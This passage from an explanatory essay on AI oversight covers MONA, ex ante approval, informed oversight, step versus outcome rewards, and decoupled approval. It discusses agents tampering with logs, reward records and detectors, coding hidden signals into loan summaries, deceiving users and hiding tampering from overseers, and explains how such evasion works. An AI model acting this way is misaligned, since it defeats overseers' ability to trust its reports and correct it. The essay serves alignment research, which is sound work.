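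Each removal, taken alone, withholds information. But a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every version still on it will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and they prove that some optimal solution always avoids this kind of interference. The assistant wouldn't have to shorten the list if it could send messages freely, but in practice messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

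Hiding information can also help people who make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary explains only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user picks the better setting with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference in value that the user expects. After reading the summary, the user expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly about 98% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, the user is almost always right when the difference is 7, but right only 73% of the time when it is 1. The average is then 3.86. The summary's small advantage depends on the assumption that people choose more carelessly when they know that little is at stake. The formula doesn't count the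 time it takes to read the manual, which would favor the summary further.

In another example, an assistant wants to learn whether a user prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary processors, so that it can schedule later jobs without asking. Both available machines are the ordinary kind, but the assistant displays one as a graphics machine and watches which the user picks. This can be optimal in the model if the user picks whichever machine looks better. Many people would object to the false display even if it saved them questions later, and the assistant doesn't need it if the user can state a preference directly.

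In one simulation, a user chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The user saw one number for each product, while the assistant saw the other number for some of them and could hide products from the user. When the assistant saw none of these numbers, each product it hid lowered the average value of the user's choice. The more it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, but hiding too many made less use of what the user knew. If the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them.

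All these benefits depend on the assistant sharing the user's goals. An agent that maximizes ratings might shorten a list to help the user or to hide its mistakes, and the shortened list could look the same either way. An overseer who penalized every omission would discourage the useful ones too, and might get long, unwanted logs like those in the NumPy example. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose to users when they are withholding information and let users override them.

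## Can an overseer rate well without learning from past outcomes?

If an agent can make its results look better than they are, an overseer might prefer to ignore results. They could rate each action beforehand and give a low rating to anything they don't understand. In a comment on one of Christiano's essays about designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why this wouldn't be enough. Christiano thought an overseer who ignored what had worked in the past would get a less capable agent. But an overseer who learns from past results can bring back the problems of rating in hindsight, even if they rate every new action before seeing its outcome.

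### Rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand

Dai accepted that low ratings for puzzling actions would limit the agent to the overseer's level. This seemed fine because agents could later help make the overseer more capable. The agent could also explain each action it proposed.

Christiano replied that some action X may work even though it is very hard to find out why. For example, a baker may know that resting the dough overnight improves the bread without knowing any chemistry. Christiano thought it plausible that people rely heavily on this kind of knowledge when they act intelligently. An overseer who insists on a reason will not approve X. Making the overseer more capable may not help for a long time, because by the time they can understand X, the agent may have found a more sophisticated action Y whose benefits are even harder to understand.

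In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

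The rule is also hard to apply. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that they don't, so there are no fully understood actions to approve. An explanation from the agent may not be enough, because the overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, and the agent proposing it has little reason to give that help.

Dai suggested that the explanation could simply be that X has worked before, and that the overseer could look at the evidence. Christiano answered that if "well it worked, didn't it?" is a good enough explanation, the agent may again know something that the overseer doesn't, such as why an action that looked good wasn't actually good.

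Dai had assumed that the overseer rates an action highly only if they can foresee its good consequences themselves, as *Approval directed agents* implies. Christiano agreed that they had been confusing two designs. If the overseer approves only what they can foresee, the agent is less competitive, and the obvious way to make it competitive makes it unsafe.

### How a good record can hide an attack

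Christiano then added that even without hindsight, an approval-directed agent faces the same risks when its overseer expects X to go well because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". He still thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out.

Dai gave the example of someone who defends a computer network and whose attack detector is imperfect. They try various defenses, and one happens to make the detector miss attacks. That defense appears to work, so they use it more.

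In a hypothetical example, attackers strike once a week, and the overseer has a 100-week record for each of two defenses. Installing security updates stops 80 of the 100 attacks, and the detector flags 18 of the 20 that get through. Changing the network's routing stops none of the attacks but sends most of the attackers' traffic around the detector, which flags only 5 of the 100.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Attacks the detector notices | Weeks that look clean |
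|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates | 20 | 18 | 82 |
| New routing | 100 | 5 | 95 |

The agent now proposes a defense for next week. The overseer uses the record to forecast a 95% chance of a clean week with the new routing and 82% with the updates, so it rates the routing higher. This is still ex ante approval, because the overseer rates the action before seeing its outcome. But the forecast is based on the detector's reports from earlier weeks, so the detector's error still affects the rating.

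A strictly myopic agent gains nothing in the first week by starting a good record, because the record only raises later ratings. But the record can start without that incentive if somebody tries the routing change once, by chance or for some unrelated reason, and sees a clean week. From then on, the overseer credits the action for the results it remembers, as ordinary reinforcement learning credits actions for later rewards.

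This route is slower and narrower than hindsight approval. A type of action has to recur before it has a record, so past outcomes give the overseer little help in rating an elaborate plan that nobody has tried. The overseer also has to decide which past actions resemble the new one. An agent could win approval for a harmful change by making it look like routine updates that have always gone well.

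The overseer could check the record against other evidence, for example by searching for stolen data after a few of the apparently quiet weeks. But Christiano later pointed out that if developers discover tampering long afterwards and train the agent against it, the agent may learn either not to tamper or to avoid only the tampering that people eventually discover.

### Would a person make the same mistake?

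Dai doubted that the agent added much to the danger. The overseer could ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve an action with bad effects they hadn't foreseen, but they would make the same mistake acting alone.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they find a great action by luck or run a very powerful search. He considered such searches frightening for the same reason the agent is. Dai's story about the detector was partly a response to this argument. A person who repeats whatever has worked doesn't always understand why it works, and can blind their own detector without any AI.

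Both points can be right, because the risk depends on how many options somebody tries. Suppose one in 10,000 network settings blinds the detector. A person who tries 20 settings has about a 0.2% chance of hitting one of them. An agent that uses the same reasoning but tries 100,000 is almost certain to hit one, and it will then prefer that setting because the results look so good.

### Knowing what the agent knows

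Christiano proposes informed oversight as a solution, where the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. If the agent knows that the new routing avoids the detector, the overseer would know it too, and a record of clean weeks would no longer impress them.

An overseer can be smarter than the agent in general and still fail to do this. Suppose somebody asks an agent for an original picture, and it adapts an existing one. The agent needed to know only that one picture, but an overseer checking for originality may have to consider every existing picture. Developers can show the overseer what the agent looked at while it worked, but they would need new techniques to find a picture that the network memorized during training.

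Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning raises a similar difficulty. Arbital's *Informed oversight* notes that the overseer would have to understand something about the agent's mental architecture, and that a solution with weaker requirements would be better.

Another approach is to reward the agent for explaining its actions. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers an agent that maximizes the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the routing change would be rated 0.9 with a vague explanation and 0.2 with an honest one, and only the honest one earns a bonus of 0.5. The honest explanation then totals 0.7, so the agent does better by being vague. A larger bonus would make the honest explanation score higher here, but developers would have to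 set it without knowing how much the agent could gain by staying vague.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general form of the problem. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may use information about the tampering to predict the footage, but the footage itself won't reveal the tampering. The paper presents extracting this information from the model as an open problem central to aligning powerful systems.

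Dai raised a further worry about any method that inspects the agent's thoughts. Training may reinforce a line of thought unrelated to deception because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. An overseer who looks for a plan to blind the detector would find none, because the agent never had one. Another researcher replied that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer could inspect earlier versions and catch the flaw as it developed. Dai was less sure that future training methods would be so gradual.

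Amplification is supposed to provide an overseer who knows enough. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI model, and combines the answers. To help evaluate the routing change, one copy could trace where the traffic goes while another checks what the detector can still monitor. Developers then train a new, faster model with this combined overseer's help and repeat the process.

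For this to work, the question has to divide into parts that the copies can answer. The combined overseer also has to know everything the new agent knows, and Christiano saw no guarantee of that. Training on huge amounts of data can teach an agent regularities too complicated to convey in a few hints. The overseer can study the same data but may not learn the same things from it. Alignment Newsletter describes ascription universality, a stronger standard that Christiano later proposed, under which the overseer knows everything that any other agent could know.

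The expense may be easier to manage. Christiano thought developers could afford an overseer who costs ten times as much to run as the agent if they needed ratings for fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. Developers would then need training methods that can learn from so few ratings.

### The price of pure foresight

As long as an overseer can't know what the agent knows, refusing to use results will make the agent perform somewhat worse. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach with their method. They accept this loss because the method also avoids harmful strategies that people can't understand.

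How much performance is lost by rating actions in advance depends partly on whether the overseer may use a track record. Someone with statistics from millions of finished Go games might have approved Move 37 before it was played, because moves like it tended to win. An overseer can safely trust a record of wins in Go, but perhaps not a record of weeks without a reported incident on the network. The overseer therefore has the strongest reason to avoid using a record when the measure of success is unreliable, which also makes it hard to tell how much real performance is lost.

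An overseer who doesn't learn from past outcomes could be considerably worse at rating practical work. Christiano compared reading an engineer's code with running it, and considered running it an extremely helpful test. He expected this test to matter more as engineers get better and reviewers become less able to judge their decisions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a program can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

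### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Mathematics gives some idea of the drawbacks of rating without outcomes, because researchers can reward either each step of a solution or only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. By current standards, the model is very small and the problems are very easy.

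Uesato and colleagues counted wrong final answers and, separately, solutions that had the correct final answer but at least one faulty step. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right number of face masks.

| Training method | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
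| Imitating people's written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the reward model also helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem, while the first two rows used a majority vote. The figures for faulty steps are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if only one did.

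The first two rows suggest that training on answers alone gets about as many problems right as training on full solutions, but produces more bad reasoning. It only requires people to supply a few characters per problem instead of a full solution.

The last row comes closest here to showing how much performance is lost when actions are rated before their outcomes are known. The researchers treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 candidates for it, and kept the one that the reward model rated highest. This method is close to MONA, and it did almost as well as the one in the row above. But the reward model had also learned from final answers, because the researchers had only 1,560 labeled solutions and so started it from the model they had trained on final answers. The people who labeled the steps could also see a correct reference solution.

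The model trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer was surprisingly good at judging individual steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. In this case, training on which past solutions had succeeded allowed the model to judge new steps in advance.

Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same elsewhere. In mathematics, a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer, so right answers are fairly good evidence of sound steps. In other tasks, bad behavior can improve the measured result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. The detector is another example, because the defense that stopped no attacks had the better record.

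In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 labels on individual solution steps written by a model based on GPT-4, then trained a reward model to pick the best of many attempts. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on step labels scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

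The two main reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using a large model in place of the human labelers. The models trained on step feedback again performed better. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They attributed the result to more precise feedback, since step labels show where a solution went wrong, not just that its answer was wrong.

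This result doesn't measure how much an overseer loses by rating on foresight alone, because the labelers had the correct final answers, though not reference solutions. Most of the solutions they saw had also been picked for being convincing but ending in a wrong answer. The researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions against these ratings, so it couldn't learn to write steps that merely looked right. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers do train an agent on step ratings with ordinary reinforcement learning, it will look for a process that looks good and also gets a high final reward, as their coding agent did.

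More recent methods often rely on outcomes even more directly. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels now come mostly from human annotators or from the results of sampled continuations. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model complete the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this method as a source of approval for MONA. It has the same structure as the frozen-model test in their loan experiment.

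Other methods give the judge the correct answer. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro labeled each step after seeing the problem and the correct final answer, and a smaller model learned to predict its labels. The smaller model also received the correct answer when it judged new solutions. This is a reasonable way to test reasoning on solved problems, but it can't be used when nobody knows the answer.

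Step judges can also fail on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step judges typically didn't generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the set Lightman and colleagues used. They also did worse than general language models asked to criticize each step. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that whether a single action was correct often isn't clear-cut, so developers have to estimate its value from eventual outcomes. It adds that a learned judge of steps is as open to gaming as a learned judge of answers.

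Some researchers have tried checking steps mechanically to avoid relying on either outcomes or opinions. *LeanPRM* trains a judge to read proofs in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has a program check each step against the declared types of its inputs and outputs. Neither check needs a record of what worked before. But such a type check can confirm that a step in a restaurant booking produced a date, but not that it was the date the diners wanted.

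## How much outcome information can the overseer use before the protection is lost?

Results give an overseer useful evidence about an action, but waiting for the final result before rating it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, which they order roughly from most to least safe. They expect agents to earn more measured reward as approval depends more on outcomes, but partly through reward hacks and strategies that people find harder to understand.

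### One loan summary, rated six ways

In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application and then decides from that summary, scoring 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The applicant's nationality, which the agent isn't supposed to use, always predicts the right decision, while income and expenses predict it only 70% of the time.

Suppose the agent can write three kinds of summary. A neutral one sets out the finances. A slanted one gives the same facts but sounds warmer about Welsh applicants than English ones, which sways readers without their noticing. A coded one mentions the applicant's age first if they are Welsh and last if they are English, an order that means nothing to anyone except the agent.

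Suppose the overseer would decide correctly 70% of the time from a neutral or coded summary and 90% of the time from a slanted one, while the agent can read both signals perfectly. The table shows the average approval each summary would then receive.

| Source of approval | Neutral | Slanted | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The overseer's estimate of the action's value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
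| A prediction market whose traders spot the slant | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A simulation that the overseer finishes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A simulation that the agent finishes | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| The real outcome | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

With the safest method, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the summary would help, without learning what actually happens. The agent can still gain by making a summary sound more useful than it is, but it gains nothing from hidden signals. The method is also the most restrictive, because it rewards only summaries that the overseer would know how to use.

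The overseer can instead estimate how useful the summary will be if the agent carries on. This gives the agent more good summaries to choose from, such as one that sets out the figures for a credit-risk formula that the overseer couldn't work through but knows the agent can. Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. They expect this method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. However, the agent can now also impress the overseer by exaggerating what it will do with the figures.

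An overseer who wants to allow still more strategies can consult a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. If real applications recorded when people paid their rent, a team might find that early payers rarely default. The overseer could then approve a summary that mentions early rent payments, even though they would never have discovered the pattern themselves. But the predictor may also expect a summary to work for a reason the overseer would reject.

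In the next case, the overseer reads the summary, makes the decision in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and bases their approval on the score, which shows how well the summary worked on them. A layout that stops them from misreading a figure now gets higher approval, even if they wouldn't have predicted that it would help. The slanted summary also gets higher approval, because it nudges the overseer into completing the hack without realizing it. In the loan experiment, a frozen model took the overseer's role and the hack returned.

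The coded summary still earns nothing extra, since the overseer can't read the code. But the overseer can't use the figures for the credit-risk formula either, so they lose their value. Moving down the ranking can therefore remove good actions as well as add them.

A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues described a similar design for models that reason in many steps. A strong model takes one step, a weaker model finishes the problem, and the strong model's reward depends on the final result. The commenter liked the closer link to real results but acknowledged that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack. Another commenter thought the weaker model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably.

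If the agent finishes the simulation itself, it can read its own code, so writing the coded summary increases its reward. Writing honest notes too dense for anyone else to follow does too. With a perfect simulator, the agent's incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Some protection remains if the simulator is imperfect, because the agent gains nothing by exploiting parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, if nationality had no connection with repayment among the simulated applicants, both hidden signals would earn 0.4 again. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing but note that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

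Finally, the overseer can wait for the real outcome and use it to score the summary, but then myopic optimization no longer offers any benefit. The agent can earn a higher score by using facts that no simulator contains, such as the closure of a local factory. If it could reach the repayment records, it could also earn a higher score by altering them.

*RLHS* used simulated purchases to train shopping chatbots. These come closest to a simulation that the overseer finishes, because the customer decides what to buy.

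### What is wrong with a prediction market?

In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and the price of a bet reflects their combined estimate of its probability. Farquhar and colleagues have taken different positions on whether an overseer may use such a market.

In the section of their paper on constructing approval, they allow prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and entire research projects. They write that the main thing to avoid is using the actual outcome of the agent's action. Their January 2025 blog post also lists a prediction market as an acceptable source. But when they rank the six methods, they warn that a market could reward the hack in the loan task. About three months later, they ruled out any very accurate way of simulating the future, such as a prediction market.

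Suppose traders can buy a share that pays $1 if the agent's decision turns out to be right. With a neutral summary, it should cost about $0.70. A trader who notices that slanted summaries lead to the right decision 90% of the time can buy at $0.70 and expect to make $0.20. As others do the same, the price rises toward $0.90. The overseer converts this into an approval of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and so rewards the slant. The traders have no reason to explain their confidence, and may not know that nationality is off limits. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, meaning that the overseer relies on people whose interests differ from the overseer's.

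A market follows the rule that approval must not depend on what actually happened, since traders set the price before the decision. But it breaks a second rule, that the agent should gain only from plans whose merit the overseer can see, because it supplies a forecast without the reasons for it. In the discussion of the blog post, a reader objected that traders might correctly guess that a plan would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome, without understanding how. The reply accepted that, with a market, individual people can no longer be said to understand the agent's strategy.

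An overseer who never observes an outcome can still teach the agent to cheat if their approval perfectly predicts the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect on average, a MONA agent will also behave optimally in the original task. They present this as evidence that MONA can solve any task if the approval is good enough. But "optimally" means earning the most measured reward, and in the loan task the highest measured reward comes from using nationality.

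The causal diagrams do not show this. When a forecast replaces the observed result, no arrow runs from later states to the approval, so the agent has no control incentive over those states. The agent still slants the summary, because doing so raises the forecast. In the earlier formulas, the overseer's forecast F has become as accurate as the agent's forecast P, so the two kinds of rating favor the same actions.

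The protection therefore depends on the forecaster missing things the agent knows. Traders who miss the slant would price all three summaries the same. Better traders would help the overseer recognize good plans, but would also reward more hacks.

This holds only if the forecast concerns a faulty measure of success. In the gridworld with the camera, the overseer forecast perfectly and the agent didn't cheat, because the forecast was about what the designers wanted. In the loan task, an overseer could likewise ask traders whether an audit will find that nationality affected the decision. The auditor can change the nationality on the application and see whether the decision changes. But somebody has to suspect nationality before running this audit, and for most hacks nobody will know which fact to change.

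A predictor that gives reasons may be safer than a price. In another proposal from the discussion of the blog post, AI debaters would argue about which of two reasoning steps is better until they convinced a human rater. A judge model would learn to imitate the human's verdicts and supply the approval. The human would prefer several understandable steps to one correct leap that they couldn't follow, and a debater could point out that a seemingly irrelevant remark might hide a message. The rating would therefore still depend on what the overseer understands, provided that the debaters don't collude or wear the human down. The proposer thought the human's feedback would probably remain reliable for agents that were not yet superhuman and for reasoning shorter than about a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

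### Watching the first results and forecasting the rest

Christiano suggested a compromise that doesn't appear in the ranking. After the agent acts, the overseer can observe the short-term consequences and use them to forecast the long-term ones. He argued that somebody has to forecast eventually, because no agent can learn by waiting 40 years for each result. And if the training process can use early evidence, the overseer might as well use it too.

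Early evidence is incomplete even when nobody tampers with it. Christiano preferred to have overseers compare two actions, since people find this easier than scoring each one. But usually only one of the actions can happen. An overseer judging whether a cup of coffee was good for Alice can watch her for an hour after she drinks it, but has to guess how she would have felt without it. Christiano considered this extra noise manageable, since reinforcement learning already has to handle noise.

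In the smallest version, which Rohin Shah recommended for web browsing, the overseer sees the page that loads after each click. By the test for control incentives, this gives the agent a reason to control the next page but nothing after it. A reader of the blog post suggested also letting the overseer undo a click that turned out badly, where the software allows it.

The longer the overseer waits before rating an action, the more evidence the agent can tamper with. In the essay *Mechanism 1*, Christiano imagines a company that judges AI-written code by running it, then checking its resource use and what users report in the first hour. This favors good code, but also code that hides problems, tampers with logs, and fakes or destroys users' reports. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods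 of the time.

The company may then be tempted to look further ahead. If it discovers after a month that the code faked its usage figures and trains the AI against doing so, the AI may learn to hide its tampering for longer than a month. Christiano adds that this can happen through selection alone. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones, the 95% will take quick opportunities to tamper and get caught. The company then keeps the 5%, although it only wanted help with a short-term task. Each correction can leave systems that plan further ahead, until the only failures left are ones that people can't correct.

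One commenter doubted that businesses would let this happen, because tampering would hurt their profits. A respondent agreed that it would, but argued that companies can often quickly train away any problem common enough to affect them. Christiano was worried about this kind of correction.

How much an overseer can safely observe depends on how soon a hack is rewarded. In the loan summary example, even a short look ahead removes the protection, because the agent's next action is the decision itself, and seeing its result means seeing the final score.

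### Optimizing over several steps

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that builds this compromise into the training algorithm. It credits the action at step i with the average value of

r_I(i) + γ·r_I(i+1) + … + γ^M·r_I(i+M) + r_A(i+M+1)

Here r_I(i) is the immediate reward at step i, and r_A(i+M+1) is the overseer's approval of the first action after the window closes. Real rewards count inside the window, and the overseer's forecast replaces the rewards after it. Lowering γ would also make an agent more short-sighted, but the influence of later rewards would fade gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff.

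In Farquhar and colleagues' gridworld, a horizon of 1 is MONA and a horizon of 50, the whole game, is ordinary reinforcement learning. Longer horizons made agents less safe by leading to more camera-blocking, but agents with noisy approval needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task reliably.

In one test with noisy approval, the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward of 1 for a box. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than with the very noisy approval. Approval from an overseer who forecasts badly enough can therefore be worse than no approval.

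An intermediate horizon works when it is long enough to cover the intended task but too short to cover the cheat. This is why longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes. On larger grids, both the intended task and the cheat took longer, and the overall pattern stayed much the same.

In the loan task, the intended route and the cheat both take two steps, so developers can choose only between a horizon of 1, which is MONA, and a horizon of 2, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

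The size of a step matters for the same reason. If developers treated the summary and the decision as a single action, even MONA would reward the slant. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage within it. They acknowledge that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how severe.

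### Does safety fall steadily or in jumps?

Heath describes the ranking as a conjecture that safety always falls as approval depends more on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues state it more loosely and leave mapping the range in a realistic setting to future work.

For any one hack, safety is likely to fall in a jump. Suppose the approval for a loan summary combines a rater's opinion with the score of a decision that the overseer makes from it, and let w be the weight on the score. The rater gives the neutral summary 0.8 and the slanted one 0.7, because the tone seems slightly off. The decisions score 0.4 and 0.8 on average, as before. The slanted summary earns more when

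0.7(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

which is true when w is above 0.2. Below that point, the outcome information does no harm as far as this hack is concerned. Above it, the agent does better by slanting every summary.

If the rater doesn't notice the tone and gives both summaries 0.8, the score breaks the tie, and the slanted summary gets a higher reward at any weight above zero. This is a serious problem for any plan to use just a little outcome information, because the hacks that take the least of it to reinforce are the ones the overseer can't detect. With a very small weight, the agent would at least learn the hack slowly, which might give developers time to find it by other means.

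In the gridworld results, the share of starting positions from which the agent cheats rises as the horizon grows. From any one position, the agent either blocks the camera or doesn't, so many abrupt changes at different horizons can look like a gradual decline in protection.

Training an overseer on outcomes could also gradually weaken the protection. One reader of the blog post proposed that a trusted but weaker model should judge a stronger model's ideas and learn which ones worked. The replies warned that, with enough training, the weaker model would accept whatever the stronger one suggested and no longer constrain it. With only a little training, its behavior would fall somewhere between how it acted before training and this full acceptance, with no guarantee of where.

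The direct evidence comes from the loan task, where nationality affected decisions when approval came from a frozen model's decisions, but not when an AI rater read the summaries. The protection was therefore lost somewhere between estimating a result and playing it out. A prediction market falls between the two, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't test one. The overseers in Heath's pilot had learned from games played to the end, but the agents trained so briefly that they mostly failed at the task and had little chance to cheat, so the pilot doesn't settle the question either.

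Even the order of the ranking may depend on how good the predictor is. If traders also worked out that the agent mentions Welsh applicants' ages first, the market would reward the coded summary. A simulation finished by the overseer would not reward the summary, although Farquhar and colleagues rank the simulation as less safe than the market.

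## Does it help to rate actions that were not carried out or answers that nobody read?

By the time an overseer rates an action, the agent may have changed the log, the overseer's opinions or the file that stores the rating. Several schemes are meant to stop the agent from benefiting from such changes. For example, an overseer can rate an action that the agent considered but didn't take, or score an answer that nobody read. Each makes some kind of tampering pointless but also gives up information or useful influence.

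### Rating a different action

With ex ante approval, the overseer rates an action before its outcome is known, so the outcome can't affect the overseer's judgment. But the rating still has to reach the training algorithm, and an agent that can edit the file where ratings are stored can get a high score for an action the overseer disliked.

The agent could describe each action and wait for a rating before acting. The overseer could then also veto bad actions, but somebody would have to be present at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a more practical method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks the overseer to rate the second, k. Training then uses only the rating of k:

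θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the adjustment, and d is the recorded rating, which a may have corrupted. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary myopic training on approval.

In one of their examples, an agent can either work or tamper. The overseer's true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating is recorded next. In ordinary training, the recorded ratings are therefore 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average recorded rating is 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working is rated 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

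Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average value of each update. The corruption depends on a, which is independent of k, so its average contribution is the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. But some actions, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing, might raise only their own ratings. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, the average ratings become 1 for working and 10p for tampering, so training reinforces tampering once p exceeds 10%. They suspect that the protection still works if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

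Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Another version of the method uses Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a rating for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. When it favors tampering, it is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so most of the inflated ratings go to tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. They ran the two-action example 100 times with and without the correction. The agent favored working over tampering on more than 80% of steps in 98% of the runs with the correction, compared with 15% of the runs without it.

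### Apples and blocks

In the main experiment, agents collect apples in a simulated 3D world. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback.

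| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval, before any decoupling. An agent trained this way gathered apples until it came across a block, threw the block to raise its score, and went back to gathering apples. It didn't seek out blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

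These results come from two runs of each method, with about 100 million steps for the approval agents. The overseer was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human overseers would do. In another task, the overseer had learned to disapprove of tampering, and agents trained on ordinary myopic approval tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling could reduce tampering very little.

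Decoupled approval makes rating harder because the rated action, k, is usually never carried out, so the overseer has to imagine its results. The rating is therefore always ex ante approval, and the agent learns nothing from how well its actual action, a, turned out. The agent also carries out a before anybody has rated it, so the overseer can't veto it.

Decoupling protects the record of the overseer's judgment but doesn't improve the judgment itself. A harmful action that looks good to the overseer will get a high rating whether or not the agent carries it out. The frozen model in the loan experiment, which the MONA paper relates to decoupled approval, still rewarded slanted summaries.

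### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world, and if it is rewarded when its predictions come true, it may gain by making self-fulfilling predictions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody sees.

After the oracle answers, a random event called an erasure happens with some small probability. If it does, an automated system hides the answer, waits for the real result, and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

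R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if not, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle scores best on average by giving its honest expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)². The best answer is therefore the average value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

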